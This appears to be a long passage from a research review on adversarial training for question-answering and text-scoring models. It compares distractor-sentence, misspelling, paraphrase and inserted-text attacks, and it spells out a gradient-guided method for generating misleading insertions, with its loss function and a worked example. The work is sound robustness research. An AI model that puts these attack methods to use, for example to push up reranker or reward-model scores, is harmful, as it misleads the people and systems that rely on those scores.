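Even after training on AddSentDiverse, the model scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on unaltered passages. Wang and Bansal suspected it had trouble with antonyms. Word representations are learned from context, and antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two extra yes/no inputs for each word in the passage and the question, indicating whether the other text contained a synonym or an antonym of that word.

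Without adversarial training, the new inputs raised the AddSent score only from 42.45 to 44.60. With adversarial training, they raised it from 76.95 to 78.91. They also raised the score on unaltered passages from 83.49 to 84.49, almost the level of a model with no adversarial training. Wang and Bansal's explanation is that ordinary SQuAD passages contain too few misleading sentences to teach a model how to use the inputs.

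The new inputs come from WordNet, the dictionary database that AddSent also uses to choose its antonyms. An antonym listed there does indicate that a sentence is about something else, but it is also a trace of how AddSent builds sentences. The reported tests of the new inputs cover only AddSent and unaltered passages, so they cannot show which of these signals the model relies on.

Most of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent, 88 (64%), were on questions it also got wrong without the added sentence. In another 46 (33%), it chose an answer from the added sentence, mainly where AddSent had swapped one name for another or where the sentence was malformed and did answer the question. Name swaps are more common than the antonym changes that the synonym and antonym inputs addressed. When Jia and Liang examined 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures, they found a changed name in 75 and an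 antonym in 33.

### Changing the number of added sentences

AddSentDiverse still adds exactly one sentence. *Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024), a small single-author study, varied the number. Marcus used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write five false sentences for each SQuAD question. For "Rudyard Kipling was an influential spokesman for what?", one was "Robert Frost was an influential spokesman for oranges." Marcus then trained six copies of ELECTRA-Small, a smaller relative of ELECTRA-base, each with a different number of these sentences, from zero to five, at the end of every passage.

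The copy trained without false sentences scored 83.9 F1 on unaltered passages and 29.3 with one false sentence at the end. The others compared as follows:

| False sentences in the test | Trained with one at the end | Trained with four or five at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 84.2 | over 75 |
| Two at the end | 34.4 | over 75 |
| Two to five at the start | at most 26 | over 70 |
| One at the start | 24.1 | under 40 |

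The model trained with one false sentence per passage seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and little else. When a passage ended with two false sentences, the second-to-last could still mislead it. On every test with false sentences at the start, it did worse than the model with no adversarial training. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF, by contrast, improved slightly on AddSentMod. One possible reason is that they mixed in unaltered passages, whereas Marcus put a false sentence in every training passage.

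The models trained with four or five false sentences could handle five at the start of a passage, where none had appeared in training, but failed when there was only one. Marcus is unsure why. A simple rule about position, such as ignoring the end of a passage, can't explain this result because it wouldn't help against sentences at the start.

One explanation that fits these results is that the models learned two shortcuts, rejecting sentences near the end that resembled the question and rejecting any wording that several sentences shared. They would then reject five sentences of the form "somebody was an influential spokesman for something" wherever they appeared, but would reject a single such sentence only near the end. Marcus did not test this, but an easy test would be to put two false sentences with very different wording at the start.

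Whatever the cause, the exception shows that a model that withstands a seemingly stronger version of an attack may still fail against a weaker one. It also weakens Marcus's conclusion that researchers should keep finding successful attacks and include many examples of each in the training data, because here many examples of one attack left a large gap in the protection against that same attack. Marcus's recommendation is close to the approach that Liu and colleagues at Baidu argue against.

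Nobody checked every false sentence by hand, and some are doubtful. One question asks what committees in the Scottish Parliament are, compared with other systems, and the false sentence compares them to elephants in the African savannah, which is absurd but does answer the question. Sentences like this probably lower all the scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the exception, because the tests at both ends of the passage draw on the same generated sentences.

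The number of false texts seems to matter less when their position varies in training. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) studied questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, using an attack that adds whole fake documents. They trained four models with four fake documents, in random positions, for each real document containing the answer. Moving the fake documents to the front changed exact match by less than half a point. Doubling their number lowered exact match by 1.2 to 3.5 points. They did not test a smaller number, the case in which Marcus's models failed.

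*NanoKnow* (2026) reports that the accuracy of nanochat, a small language model, fell from 44.7% to 37.8% when the number of irrelevant documents in its prompt rose from one to four.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a way of diagnosing why a model fails. They start with a model trained on ordinary data and continue its training on a small number of attack examples, which they compare to a vaccine. They then test it on both ordinary data and new examples of the attack. They distinguish three outcomes:

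1. The model now does about as well on the attack as on ordinary data, and its ordinary score holds up. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model was capable of learning what it needed.
2. Neither score changes. The attack has exposed a weakness in the model itself, which a little exposure cannot fix.
3. The ordinary score falls, whether or not the attack score improves. The attack examples must conflict with the ordinary data in some way, possibly because they contain a shortcut of their own.

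Adversarial SQuAD produced the third outcome. After fine-tuning on 400 examples, BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but its ordinary score had dropped by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu, Schwartz and Smith suspect that the models exploited the false sentence always being at the end. Fine-tuning only on attack examples may also have contributed to the drop. When Jia and Liang trained the same kind of model on a mixture of ordinary and attack examples, it lost only 0.7 points.

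In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, a small student study, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) tested the suspicion about position by shuffling the sentences in the test passages. Fine-tuning ELECTRA-Small on 700 randomly chosen AddOneSent examples raised its F1 score by 10.3 points when the false sentence was at the end, but by only 4.9 after shuffling. When they instead used the 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during training, the gains were 12.4 and 7.0. Position therefore seems to explain around half of the improvement. They do not say whether they kept the fine-tuning examples out of the test set, so all four gains may be too high.

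The first outcome can also mislead. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report an apparently strong example, in which adversarial training raised ELECTRA-base's exact match by 19.5 points on AddSent, to 88.4, and by 4.5 points on ordinary questions, to 90.0. But AddSent was the only attack they tested, so the model may have learned the same position shortcut as BiDAF. Their training and test data may also overlap. The training mix contained 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the number in the SQuAD development set, which they also used as a test and which is the source of the AddSent examples.

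A clearer warning comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that 100 examples were enough for one model to close the entire gap on a test of numerical reasoning, though its ordinary score fell. The model had almost certainly not learned arithmetic, since three rules about where the phrases "more than" and "less than" appear give the right label for 82% of the examples.

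In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) controlled the range of numbers used in training. They trained BERT on statements like "my marriage lasted more than 7 years", which implies that it lasted more than 2. When the training and test numbers both ranged from 2 to 999, accuracy became nearly perfect with enough examples. When all the training numbers were between 30 and 49, accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 stayed below 70%, even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the model had mostly memorised pairs of numbers.

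They found a different pattern for pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The model learned that the two sentences mean the same thing, and changing the main verb to one absent from the training examples made little difference. So what a model learns can carry over to new values of some settings even if the training data never varies them, but it is hard to tell in advance which settings these will be.

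### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

Wang and Bansal's two changes correspond to the two shortcuts that Jia and Liang had suspected. AddSentDiverse still has other regularities. It always adds one false sentence, which is generated by the same grammar rules, repeats most of the question, and has little connection with the surrounding sentences. A model could use any of these regularities to recognise the false sentence. The tests in the comparison above would not reveal this, because every AddSent variant shares them. Marcus's results show what can happen when one of these regularities changes.

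Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this problem has no complete solution. They give a tiny training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Designers could also balance pairs of words, and then longer combinations, but once every combination is balanced, the data contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing helps, but leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove every shortcut and keep the useful information.

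The prospects for AddSent are somewhat better than this suggests, because designers know which difference they want to keep, namely that the false sentence is about something else. They can vary other features, but nobody can list every feature that a model might use as a shortcut. Liu and colleagues at Baidu raise the same problem about listing attacks.

However, the list may not need to be complete, because models don't use every possible shortcut. Jiang and Bansal noticed that the titles of their fake documents appeared nowhere else in the text, so a model could have learned to discard any document with an unfamiliar title. To prevent this, they added real documents that mentioned the same titles. Models trained without this precaution did equally well when the cue was gone, so they apparently hadn't relied on it. Jiang and Bansal kept the precaution anyway, in case future models relied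 on the cue.

Developers of language models now use similar methods. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) add one to three decoy instructions and up to three irrelevant passages to some training examples. They keep the correct output the same, so that training penalises relying on position or phrasing. Unlike AddSentDiverse, this method varies the number of decoys.

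In these experiments, varying a setting during training usually removed the shortcut tied to it. Protection sometimes extended to settings left out of training, as it did for the model trained with false sentences in the middle, but for Marcus's models it failed at a setting that looks easier than the ones in training. There is no good evidence that varying one setting removes shortcuts tied to the others. Since every variant of AddSent builds its false sentence from the question, a model could pass all of these tests by learning to recognise that kind of sentence.

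## Experiments across different attack types and families

A model that learns to recognise sentences built from the question is no better protected against misspelt words, a reworded question or a new set of answer options. Testing it on these other attacks can therefore show whether adversarial training improves reading in general or only teaches the model to recognise one way of constructing attacks. The most informative design trains several copies of a model, each on a different attack, and tests every copy on every attack.

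*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used this design on RACE, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions from English examinations. Its benchmark, AdvRACE, consists of four altered versions of the same 4,934 four-option test questions.

### Four ways to alter an exam question

One RACE passage describes a meeting between Everett and a town councillor, Mr Hanson. The question asks what Everett was trying to persuade Mr Hanson to do, and the right option is "provide money for a skateboard park". The wrong options include "beautify the neighbourhood". Si and colleagues alter such questions in four ways:

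1. AddSent inserts misleading sentences, much as the original attack does. The program replaces nouns and numbers in the question with related words and one other word with its antonym, or adds "not" if it finds nothing to replace. It then attaches one of the wrong options. One result is "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood." Each passage receives two such sentences at random positions.
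2. CharSwap swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word, so that "persuade" becomes "perusade". It targets the important words in the question, along with passage words that also occur in the question or the options. About 7% of all words change.
3. Distractor extraction replaces the three wrong options with phrases copied from the passage, such as "build the ramps". A span-marking model picks phrases that look like answers, and a filter removes those that overlap much with the right answer or with each other.
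4. Distractor generation also replaces the wrong options, but with new ones from a language model trained on real exam questions. "Buy the old school" is an example.

Extraction and generation change the same part of the input in the same way, so they are two types within one family. AddSent and CharSwap are each in a separate family.

To check that the altered questions still had clear answers, Si and colleagues gave professional annotators 50 from each set and let them mark questions as unanswerable. The annotators marked at most one question per set this way. They answered 90% to 96% of the rest correctly, compared with 100% of the unaltered questions, and Si and colleagues attribute the mistakes to ordinary misreading. A fifth attack paraphrased sentences in the passage. Annotators found 15 of its 50 questions unanswerable, mostly because the paraphrase had lost key information, so Si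 and colleagues left it out of the benchmark.

However, a sample of 50 is small, and one rejection is compatible with a true rejection rate of about one in ten. At least one of the printed examples looks doubtful. Its passage explains that social networking helps people with rare diseases connect and feel less alone, and the question asks what these patients can do. The official answer is "get emotional comfort", but the new option "find other people online" seems about as good.

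### Training on one attack and testing on the others

For the transfer experiment, Si and colleagues used RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. They altered a random quarter of the training questions with one attack, added the altered copies to the full training set, and repeated this for each attack. Another model trained on all four attacks together, each applied to a quarter of the questions, so it had four times as many adversarial examples as the others. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

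| Adversarial training | Tested on unaltered questions | Tested on AddSent | Tested on CharSwap | Tested on extraction | Tested on generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| CharSwap | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Extraction | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
| Generation | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
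| All four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Training on a single attack raised accuracy against that attack by 25.7 points for AddSent, 4.7 for CharSwap, 40.6 for extraction and 17.6 for generation, an average of about 22. When the test attack differed from the training attack, the average gain over the twelve pairings was only 1 point. That average is positive only because of the two pairings within the same family, where extraction training added 4.4 points on generation and generation training added 11.5 on extraction. Over the ten pairings that cross families, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points.

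Eight of those ten changes are losses of between 1.7 and 4.5 points, with an average of 2.7. The four models lost almost as much on unaltered questions, an average of 2.5 points, so they seem to have become slightly worse at everything except the attack they trained on, rather than especially vulnerable to other attacks. Their training seems to have given them almost no protection against most other families.

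The large exception is that extraction training raised accuracy on AddSent from 62.3% to 76.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that it made the model rely less on simple text matching, which would be a real improvement in reading. But the model could instead have learned a much narrower rule, which is to reject any option that appears word for word in the passage. This rule would work on the training questions, because correct answers in RACE do not appear word for word in the passage, whereas extraction copies its wrong options from there. It would also work on AddSent, which inserts wrong options into the passage.

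The narrower rule also fits the lack of transfer in the other direction. If AddSent training taught the model to reject only options that follow a near-copy of the question, it would not help against phrases copied from elsewhere in the passage. Accuracy on extraction fell from 48.8% to 47.0%. Inserting the correct answer into the passage and checking whether the extraction-trained model rejects it could distinguish the two explanations. Si and colleagues ran a similar test, but on other models.

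Training on all four attacks raised every adversarial score but lowered the score on unaltered questions by 2.7 points. This looks like a good defence against these four attacks. The results don't show whether it protects against unseen attacks, because all four test attacks were also in the training data. Training four more models, each on three attacks, and testing each on the one left out would have measured this directly, but Si and colleagues do not report any such models.

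### When the added sentence is true

The mixed model scored 88.0%, 89.9% and 87.8% on three of the attacks, compared with 81.0% on unaltered questions. An attack should not make a question easier, so these higher scores suggest that the alterations themselves had become clues to the answers.

Si and colleagues tested this for AddSent by inserting a different sentence that combined the unaltered question with its correct answer. This should help any reader, since the passage now states the answer outright. The model without adversarial training scored 95.8%, the model trained on AddSent scored 19.7%, and the mixed model scored 11.3%.

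Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. If the two adversarially trained models had simply learned to ignore the inserted sentence, they would have done about as well as on unaltered questions, where they scored 82.1% and 81.0%. They must have used the sentence to decide which option to reject. During training, whenever an inserted sentence repeated the question and one of the options, that option was wrong. The models apparently learned to reject such options instead of making the intended check of whether the sentence is about the right people and events. The mixed model's even lower score would make sense if extraction training had also taught it to reject options that the passage repeats.

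Wang and Bansal's good results with AddSentDiverse do not rule out the same fault, because every sentence they inserted was false. The fault may be milder on SQuAD, where the sentence that answers a question often shares the question's wording, so a model that rejected all such sentences would do badly on the unaltered passages in its training set. Adding some true sentences in the AddSent format to the training data would be an obvious remedy for RACE too, though Si and colleagues did not try it.

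The two attacks that replace options were checked differently, by training and testing RoBERTa on the answer options alone, without the passage or the question. Nobody could properly answer reading questions this way, but the model scored 39.8% on the ordinary options, 73.8% on the extracted ones and 83.7% on the generated ones. Wrong options made by a program evidently differ from a right answer written by an examiner in ways that a model can detect. With generated options, the passage and question add almost nothing, since the model trained on this attack with the full text scored 86.5%, only 2.8 points higher.

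Scores near 90% on these attacks are therefore not evidence of better reading, although the mixed model also had the passage and may have used it rather than choosing answers by style. This also weakens the case for transfer within the family, since the gains between extraction and generation may come only from both attacks producing wrong options that look unlike an examiner's.

CharSwap is the only attack for which Si and colleagues found no such giveaway, though they report no special test for it. The mixed model's 6-point gain on CharSwap is the most credible part of its improvement, and its score there remained below its score on unaltered questions.

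### From added sentences to paraphrases

In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, Maharana and Bansal (2020) tested transfer on models that mark spans, using a smaller RoBERTa and SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 adds about 50,000 questions to SQuAD that the passage does not answer, and the correct response to these is that there is no answer.

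They trained one model on the ordinary questions together with an AddSentDiverse version of each. They then tested it on four other attacks:

- AddKSentDiverse inserts several false sentences at separate random positions. It is a new variant of the attack used in training.
- PerturbAnswer replaces words in the sentence that contains the answer with synonyms, leaving the answer itself alone. This is a new family.
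- PerturbQuestion rewords the question and leaves the passage alone. This is another new family.
- InvalidateAnswer deletes the sentence that contains the answer and inserts a false sentence, so the model should now report that there is no answer. It combines a familiar kind of insertion with a deletion that the training attack never makes.

In the table below, the last column is for a model trained on an equal mixture of all these attacks and AddAnswerPosition, which hides the words of the correct answer in a false sentence. It gives an idea of how much a model can gain by training on an attack directly. The F1 scores were:

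| Test | Trained on SQuAD only | Trained on SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | Trained on SQuAD and all six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false sentences | 45.31 | 76.52 | 79.44 |
| Paraphrased answer sentence | 71.97 | 77.28 | 76.42 |
| Paraphrased question | 43.67 | 45.23 | 60.91 |
| Answer sentence removed | 77.75 | 70.91 | 91.41 |

Against attacks with two false sentences, AddSentDiverse training produced about nine-tenths of the gain from training on the full mixture. Protection thus transferred well to a larger number of false sentences, whereas some of Marcus's models had been weak when the number fell.

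The improvement on paraphrased answer sentences is more interesting because it crosses attack families. AddSentDiverse training helped slightly more than training on the mixture, even though the mixture included the paraphrasing attack. Training against false sentences full of words from the question probably makes a model depend less on shared words, which would also help when synonyms remove shared words from the true sentence. However, only about a sixth of the adversarial examples in the mixture were paraphrased answer sentences, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

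AddSentDiverse training raised the score on paraphrased questions by only 1.6 points, while training on the mixture raised it by 17.2. The low scores in this row are partly due to poor paraphrases. One turns "In what country is Normandy located?" into "Where does Normany exist?", which misspells the name and drops the requirement that the answer be a country. An annotator chose the right answer for 85.6% of a sample drawn from all six attacks, but Maharana and Bansal give no separate figure for the paraphrase attack. Still, neither paraphrase score fell, so reducing one form of overstability did not noticeably worsen oversensitivity here.

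When the answer sentence was missing, AddSentDiverse training lowered F1 by 6.8 points. Maharana and Bansal conclude that the false sentence distracts the model more easily when the original answer is gone. Alternatively, the model may have learned to skip the false sentence and look for an answer elsewhere, because the training attack never removes the true one. It might then have chosen some other phrase instead of reporting that there was no answer. F1 does not distinguish between these two errors.

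Maharana and Bansal also tested whether training on more types of attack gives broader protection. They kept the number of adversarial examples the same but divided them equally among AddSentDiverse and the two kinds of paraphrase. On the two attacks left out of training, the new model scored 76.14 (two false sentences) and 71.62 (answer sentence removed), almost the same as the model trained on AddSentDiverse alone. This small test resembles the one needed to check Liu and colleagues' first claim.

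The same model reached 80.87 on AddAnswerPosition, up from 68.91 without adversarial training, so it gained some protection against a new type of inserted sentence. It is unclear whether the paraphrases contributed to this gain, because Maharana and Bansal do not report how the model trained only on AddSentDiverse performed on this attack.

Several of the scores have the same warning sign as those in AdvRACE. The full mixture scored 91.41 on InvalidateAnswer, whose passages have no answer sentence, but only 78.83 on unaltered passages. The correct response to InvalidateAnswer is always that there is no answer, so a model that recognised the attack could respond correctly without reading anything else. The mixture also scored only 68.00 with one false sentence, 11 points lower than with two. This could be a misprint, but Marcus's models also did better against several false sentences than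 against one, and better reading seems an unlikely explanation in both cases.

### Searching for a better mixture of attacks

Training on all six attacks in equal proportions reduced F1 on the unaltered development questions from 81.17 to 78.83. Maharana and Bansal then asked whether other proportions could avoid this cost. They automated the choice with a loop:

1. Choose a probability for each attack or combination of attacks.
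2. Alter the training questions according to those probabilities.
3. Train the model on the result and measure its F1 score on a small development set from the kind of data on which it should do well.
4. Use that score to choose the next set of probabilities.

The study compared two search methods, AutoAugment and BayesAugment. AutoAugment uses a small neural network, trained by trial and error, to generate three rules at a time. Each rule combines one of four misleading edits or none, one of two paraphrases or none, and one of six probabilities. This gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 possible rules and 90^3 = 729,000 possible sequences of three. BayesAugment fits a statistical model that predicts the F1 score from the probabilities, then tries the setting with the highest optimistic estimate of that score. It ran for 100 rounds and needed about a tenth of the computing resources that AutoAugment did.

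They ran a separate search for each target. On questions that neither the search nor the training had used, the F1 scores of models trained on SQuAD were:

| Attacks in training | SQuAD | NewsQA (news articles) | TriviaQA (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64 | 44.95 | 36.01 |
| Equal mixture | 78.42 | 46.30 | 37.83 |
| AutoAugment mixture | 81.06 | 46.82 | 37.88 |
| BayesAugment mixture | 80.88 | 48.95 | 40.99 |

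The learned mixtures turned the loss on SQuAD into a small gain. The gains on other kinds of text were larger, up to 4 points on NewsQA and 5 on TriviaQA. BayesAugment also added between 1.5 and 2.2 points on German, Russian and Turkish questions, which the system translated into English before answering. Training on several attacks therefore need not lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

The search found very different mixtures for each target. For SQuAD itself, BayesAugment set nine of the twelve probabilities to zero and kept only AddSentDiverse, substituting synonyms in the answer sentence, and removing the answer sentence. For TriviaQA, it used all twelve. Maharana and Bansal suggest that a diverse mixture helps most with unfamiliar text, though the mixture for NewsQA used only four.

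The reward in these searches is accuracy on unaltered questions, so a high score does not establish protection against attacks. Maharana and Bansal tested one learned mixture against attacks directly. On NewsQA passages with an AddSentDiverse sentence, the model tuned for NewsQA scored 49.54, compared with 42.39 for a model trained only on unaltered SQuAD. On paraphrased answer sentences, the scores were 45.52 and 39.95. The protection carried over from encyclopaedia articles to news, but the tuned model had seen both types of attack in training. A search of this kind can find better proportions for the attacks it is given, but it cannot add new ones.

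### Later tests of transfer

Later experiments on question answering have added results for individual pairs of attacks. *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that replaces words in the answer sentence with synonyms if they also appear in the question. The attack also adds a false version of the answer sentence, with different names and a different answer, to the end of the passage. It cut BERT's F1 score on SQuAD from 88.2 to 50.9, and training on its examples made BERT more robust to AddSent as well.

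Both attacks exploit the same dependence on shared words. When Cao and colleagues reduced the answer sentence to the answer and the content words it shared with the question, leaving out names, BERT lost only 1.8 F1 points. A model that relied less on shared words might therefore resist both attacks. But both attacks also place a false sentence at the end of the passage, so a model could also resist them by ignoring the end. The improvement is evidence of transfer to a new attack type within the same family, but because the test did not move the false sentence, its shared position may be the whole explanation.

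Adding attack types to a training set can also reduce protection against the attack already in it. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh supplemented 1,779 AddSent examples with 715 examples of four other kinds of misleading sentence, involving paraphrases, swapped names, negation and numbers. Exact match on AddSent fell from 66.6 to 63.5 for ELECTRA-small and from 88.4 to 86.1 for ELECTRA-base. They did not test other attacks, against which the added examples may have given some protection.

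Wu and colleagues tested whether training on artificially altered passages helps models handle real edits to Wikipedia articles. They retrained six models, including DeBERTa-large, on each of thirteen kinds of alteration, such as simulated scanning errors, swapped letters, deleted words and synonym substitutions. This training often improved performance on passages with real edits, sometimes by more than training on real edits did. The weakest model, DistilBERT, benefited most, and larger models tended to gain less.

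This result is more encouraging than most of those in AdvRACE, since real edits also add facts and rearrange sentences. However, the test used only questions on which the edits had misled models of this kind, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Almost any retraining changes some of a model's answers, and on questions chosen because such models failed them, many of those changes will be improvements. On the original passages, the selection favours questions the models answered correctly, so retraining is likely to lose some correct answers. This may explain part of the loss that Wu and colleagues observed on unedited passages. A control group retrained on unaltered text would show how much of the effect comes from selection.

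The most systematic recent comparison concerns models that score texts instead of answering questions. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied retrievers and rerankers, which rank passages by relevance to a query, and reward models, which rate language models' responses. They trained the models against two families of attack, one that edits a text's words or letters to raise its score and one that inserts new text.

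The word and letter attacks search through up to 512 rounds of edits. Most of them eventually succeed, so the more useful measure is how many rounds they need. For text insertion, Tamber and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to a highly relevant passage and counted the attack as successful if the score rose. The results for rerankers were:

| Training | Rounds of random letter and word edits | Rounds of word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Rounds of word swaps suggested by a language model | Success of sentence insertion |
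|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All three, plus noise in the word representations | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Protection transferred well among attacks that edit existing words. For example, training on random edits raised the number of rounds needed for gradient-guided swaps from 62 to 106. But it gave no protection against inserted sentences, and stronger training of this kind tended to make insertions more successful. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to defeat with word edits. The pattern closely resembles the one in AdvRACE, even though the models and tasks differ.

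Results differed for reward models, where training on inserted text raised the number of rounds needed for random edits from 98 to 163 and for gradient-guided swaps from 94 to 142. As with image classifiers, whether protection carries over from one attack family to another depends on the model as well as on the pair of attacks.

Combining the training methods gave the rerankers good protection against both families of attack, and their average ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 62.4. Word swaps suggested by a language model were the only attack type absent from all the training sets, so they are the best test of whether training on more types protects against an unseen one. For rerankers, the combination raised the number of rounds this attack needed from 88 to 116, but training on random edits alone raised it to 115. For retrievers and reward models, the combination beat each method used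 alone, raising the number of rounds by 30% and 71% respectively over no adversarial training. The swaps still eventually succeeded in at least 92% of cases against all three kinds of model.

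## Letting the model generate its own attacks

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how an attack should work, then trained a model on examples of it. To avoid making that decision, Liu and colleagues at Baidu used the model's own parameters to search for text that misleads it, without specifying in advance whether the text should form a sentence or follow a rule. This follows their advice to investigate a model's weaknesses and strengthen them.

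### How the loop works

The method starts with a model already trained on SQuAD and goes through these steps:

1. Freeze the model and draw a random 5% of the training questions, about 4,400 in the first round.
2. For each question, insert ten positions between two sentences of the passage. Fill each position with a mixture of words, and adjust the mixtures to mislead the model.
3. At each position, keep only the word with the greatest weight in the mixture.
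4. Add the altered passages to the training data, with the original correct answers as targets, and retrain the model.
5. Start again with the retrained model. Stop after five rounds, or earlier if the search no longer misleads the model well enough.

The mixtures make the search efficient because a word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, can change by a tiny amount, unlike the word itself. The computer can then trace the effect of each small change back through the network to find the most harmful direction, whereas AddAny has to try one word after another. Some other methods train directly on noise added to the word vectors, but Liu and colleagues turn the resulting vectors back into words.

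The mixture at position i is e_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where v_j is the vector of word j. The weights w_ij are positive and add up to 1 because the program computes them as exp(α_ij) / Σ_k exp(α_ik), and the search adjusts the numbers α. It tries to make the following total as small as possible:

L = L_a + 0.5 L_c + R

- L_a = −½ [log P(false start) + log P(false end)]. The false start and end mark a stretch in the middle of the inserted text. L_a is small when the model gives that stretch a high probability of being the answer.
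- L_c = ½ [log P(true start) + log P(true end)]. This is small when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, wherever else it looks.
- R = λ_q sim(inserted text, question) + λ_a sim(inserted text, answer sentence). To measure similarity, the program adds up the word vectors of each text and takes the cosine of the angle between the two sums.

For each batch of questions, the program randomly sets λ_q and λ_a to 10 or −10. A positive value pushes the inserted text away from the question or the answer sentence, and a negative value pulls it closer, so the generated texts vary. These weights are strong enough that a change of 0.1 in similarity counts as much as multiplying the false answer's probability by 2.7.

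The search takes up to 200 steps per question. The first round can require 875,000 passes through the model, as many as going through the whole SQuAD training set ten times.

### An example with three words

Suppose there is only one inserted position and the vocabulary is "theory", "engine" and "wood", represented by the numbers 1, 3 and 0. In the toy model, the score for answering with the word at the inserted position is the number at that position. The correct answer, "air", has a fixed score of 2, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The example leaves out the similarity term.

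- At the start, all three α values are 0, so each word has a weight of 1/3 and the mixture has the value 1.33. The false answer has a probability of 0.34 and "air" has 0.66. L_a is 1.08, L_c is −0.41, and the total loss is 0.87.
- A step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest changes the α values to −0.2, 1.0 and −0.8. The weights become 0.21, 0.68 and 0.11, and the mixture has the value 2.25. The false answer now has a probability of 0.56, and the loss is 0.16.
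- "Engine" has the greatest weight, so the program inserts it. Its own score is 3, which gives the false answer a probability of 0.73.

The altered passage then goes into the training data with "air" as its target. If retraining lowered the score of "engine" to 0.5, the next search would move towards "theory". But "theory" scores only 1, which is too low to mislead the model, so the loop would find no more attacks in this vocabulary.

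Here the real word misled the model even more than the mixture did, but a model may be vulnerable to a mixture and not to any single word in it. Liu and colleagues would ideally choose the word whose vector is closest to the mixture. Instead, they take the word with the greatest weight, and state that this is the same word if every vector has length 1 and the greatest weight is at least 0.5. This is not always true. If three such vectors point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, a mixture of 60% of the first and 40% of the third lies 0.40 from the first but only 0.17 from the second, even though the second has zero weight. Liu and colleagues keep the mixtures that succeed but do not describe checking that the final words still mislead the model, so some of the training examples may be harmless.

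### Results on five test sets

Liu and colleagues tried the method on QANet, which has no pretrained language model, on two sizes of BERT, and on ERNIE 2.0, a pretrained model from Baidu. They used five test sets made from SQuAD questions:

- AddSent, with 1,000 questions.
- AddAny, with 1,000 questions.
- AddAnyExtend, with 2,600 questions. This is their own version of AddAny, with a larger vocabulary that includes words from the passage.
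- AddAnsCtx, with 10,000 questions, which repeats the answer sentence without the answer.
- AddNegAns, with 5,000 questions, which adds a negated statement containing a false answer.

For comparison, they trained the same models on AddSentDiverse, Wang and Bansal's more varied version of AddSent. It adds about 22,000 examples to SQuAD, and five rounds of the model-driven method add at most about 24,000, so neither side had much more data. The average F1 scores on the five test sets were:

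| Model | No adversarial training | Model-driven method | AddSentDiverse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | 64.9 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT-base | 59.0 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| BERT-large | 69.2 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 75.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.4 |

The method improved all four models, and combining it with AddSentDiverse gave the best average for each model. But on its own it did worse than AddSentDiverse for three of the four.

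Liu and colleagues point out that AddSentDiverse was designed for attacks built from the question, such as AddSent and AddAny, so they look separately at the other three test sets. On those, their method gained 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse. This is their main evidence that their method protects better against types of attack it was not designed for.

### Where the gains come from

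The average of 4.7 hides large differences between the test sets. Averaged over the four models, the F1 scores and gains were:

| Test set | Score without adversarial training | Gain from the model-driven method | Gain from AddSentDiverse | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered questions | 88.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| AddSent | 55.7 | +4.4 | +26.6 | +26.8 |
| AddAny | 57.8 | +24.9 | +21.3 | +23.9 |
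| AddAnyExtend | 62.3 | +11.2 | +4.6 | +9.8 |
| AddAnsCtx | 80.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AddNegAns | 79.7 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +2.3 |

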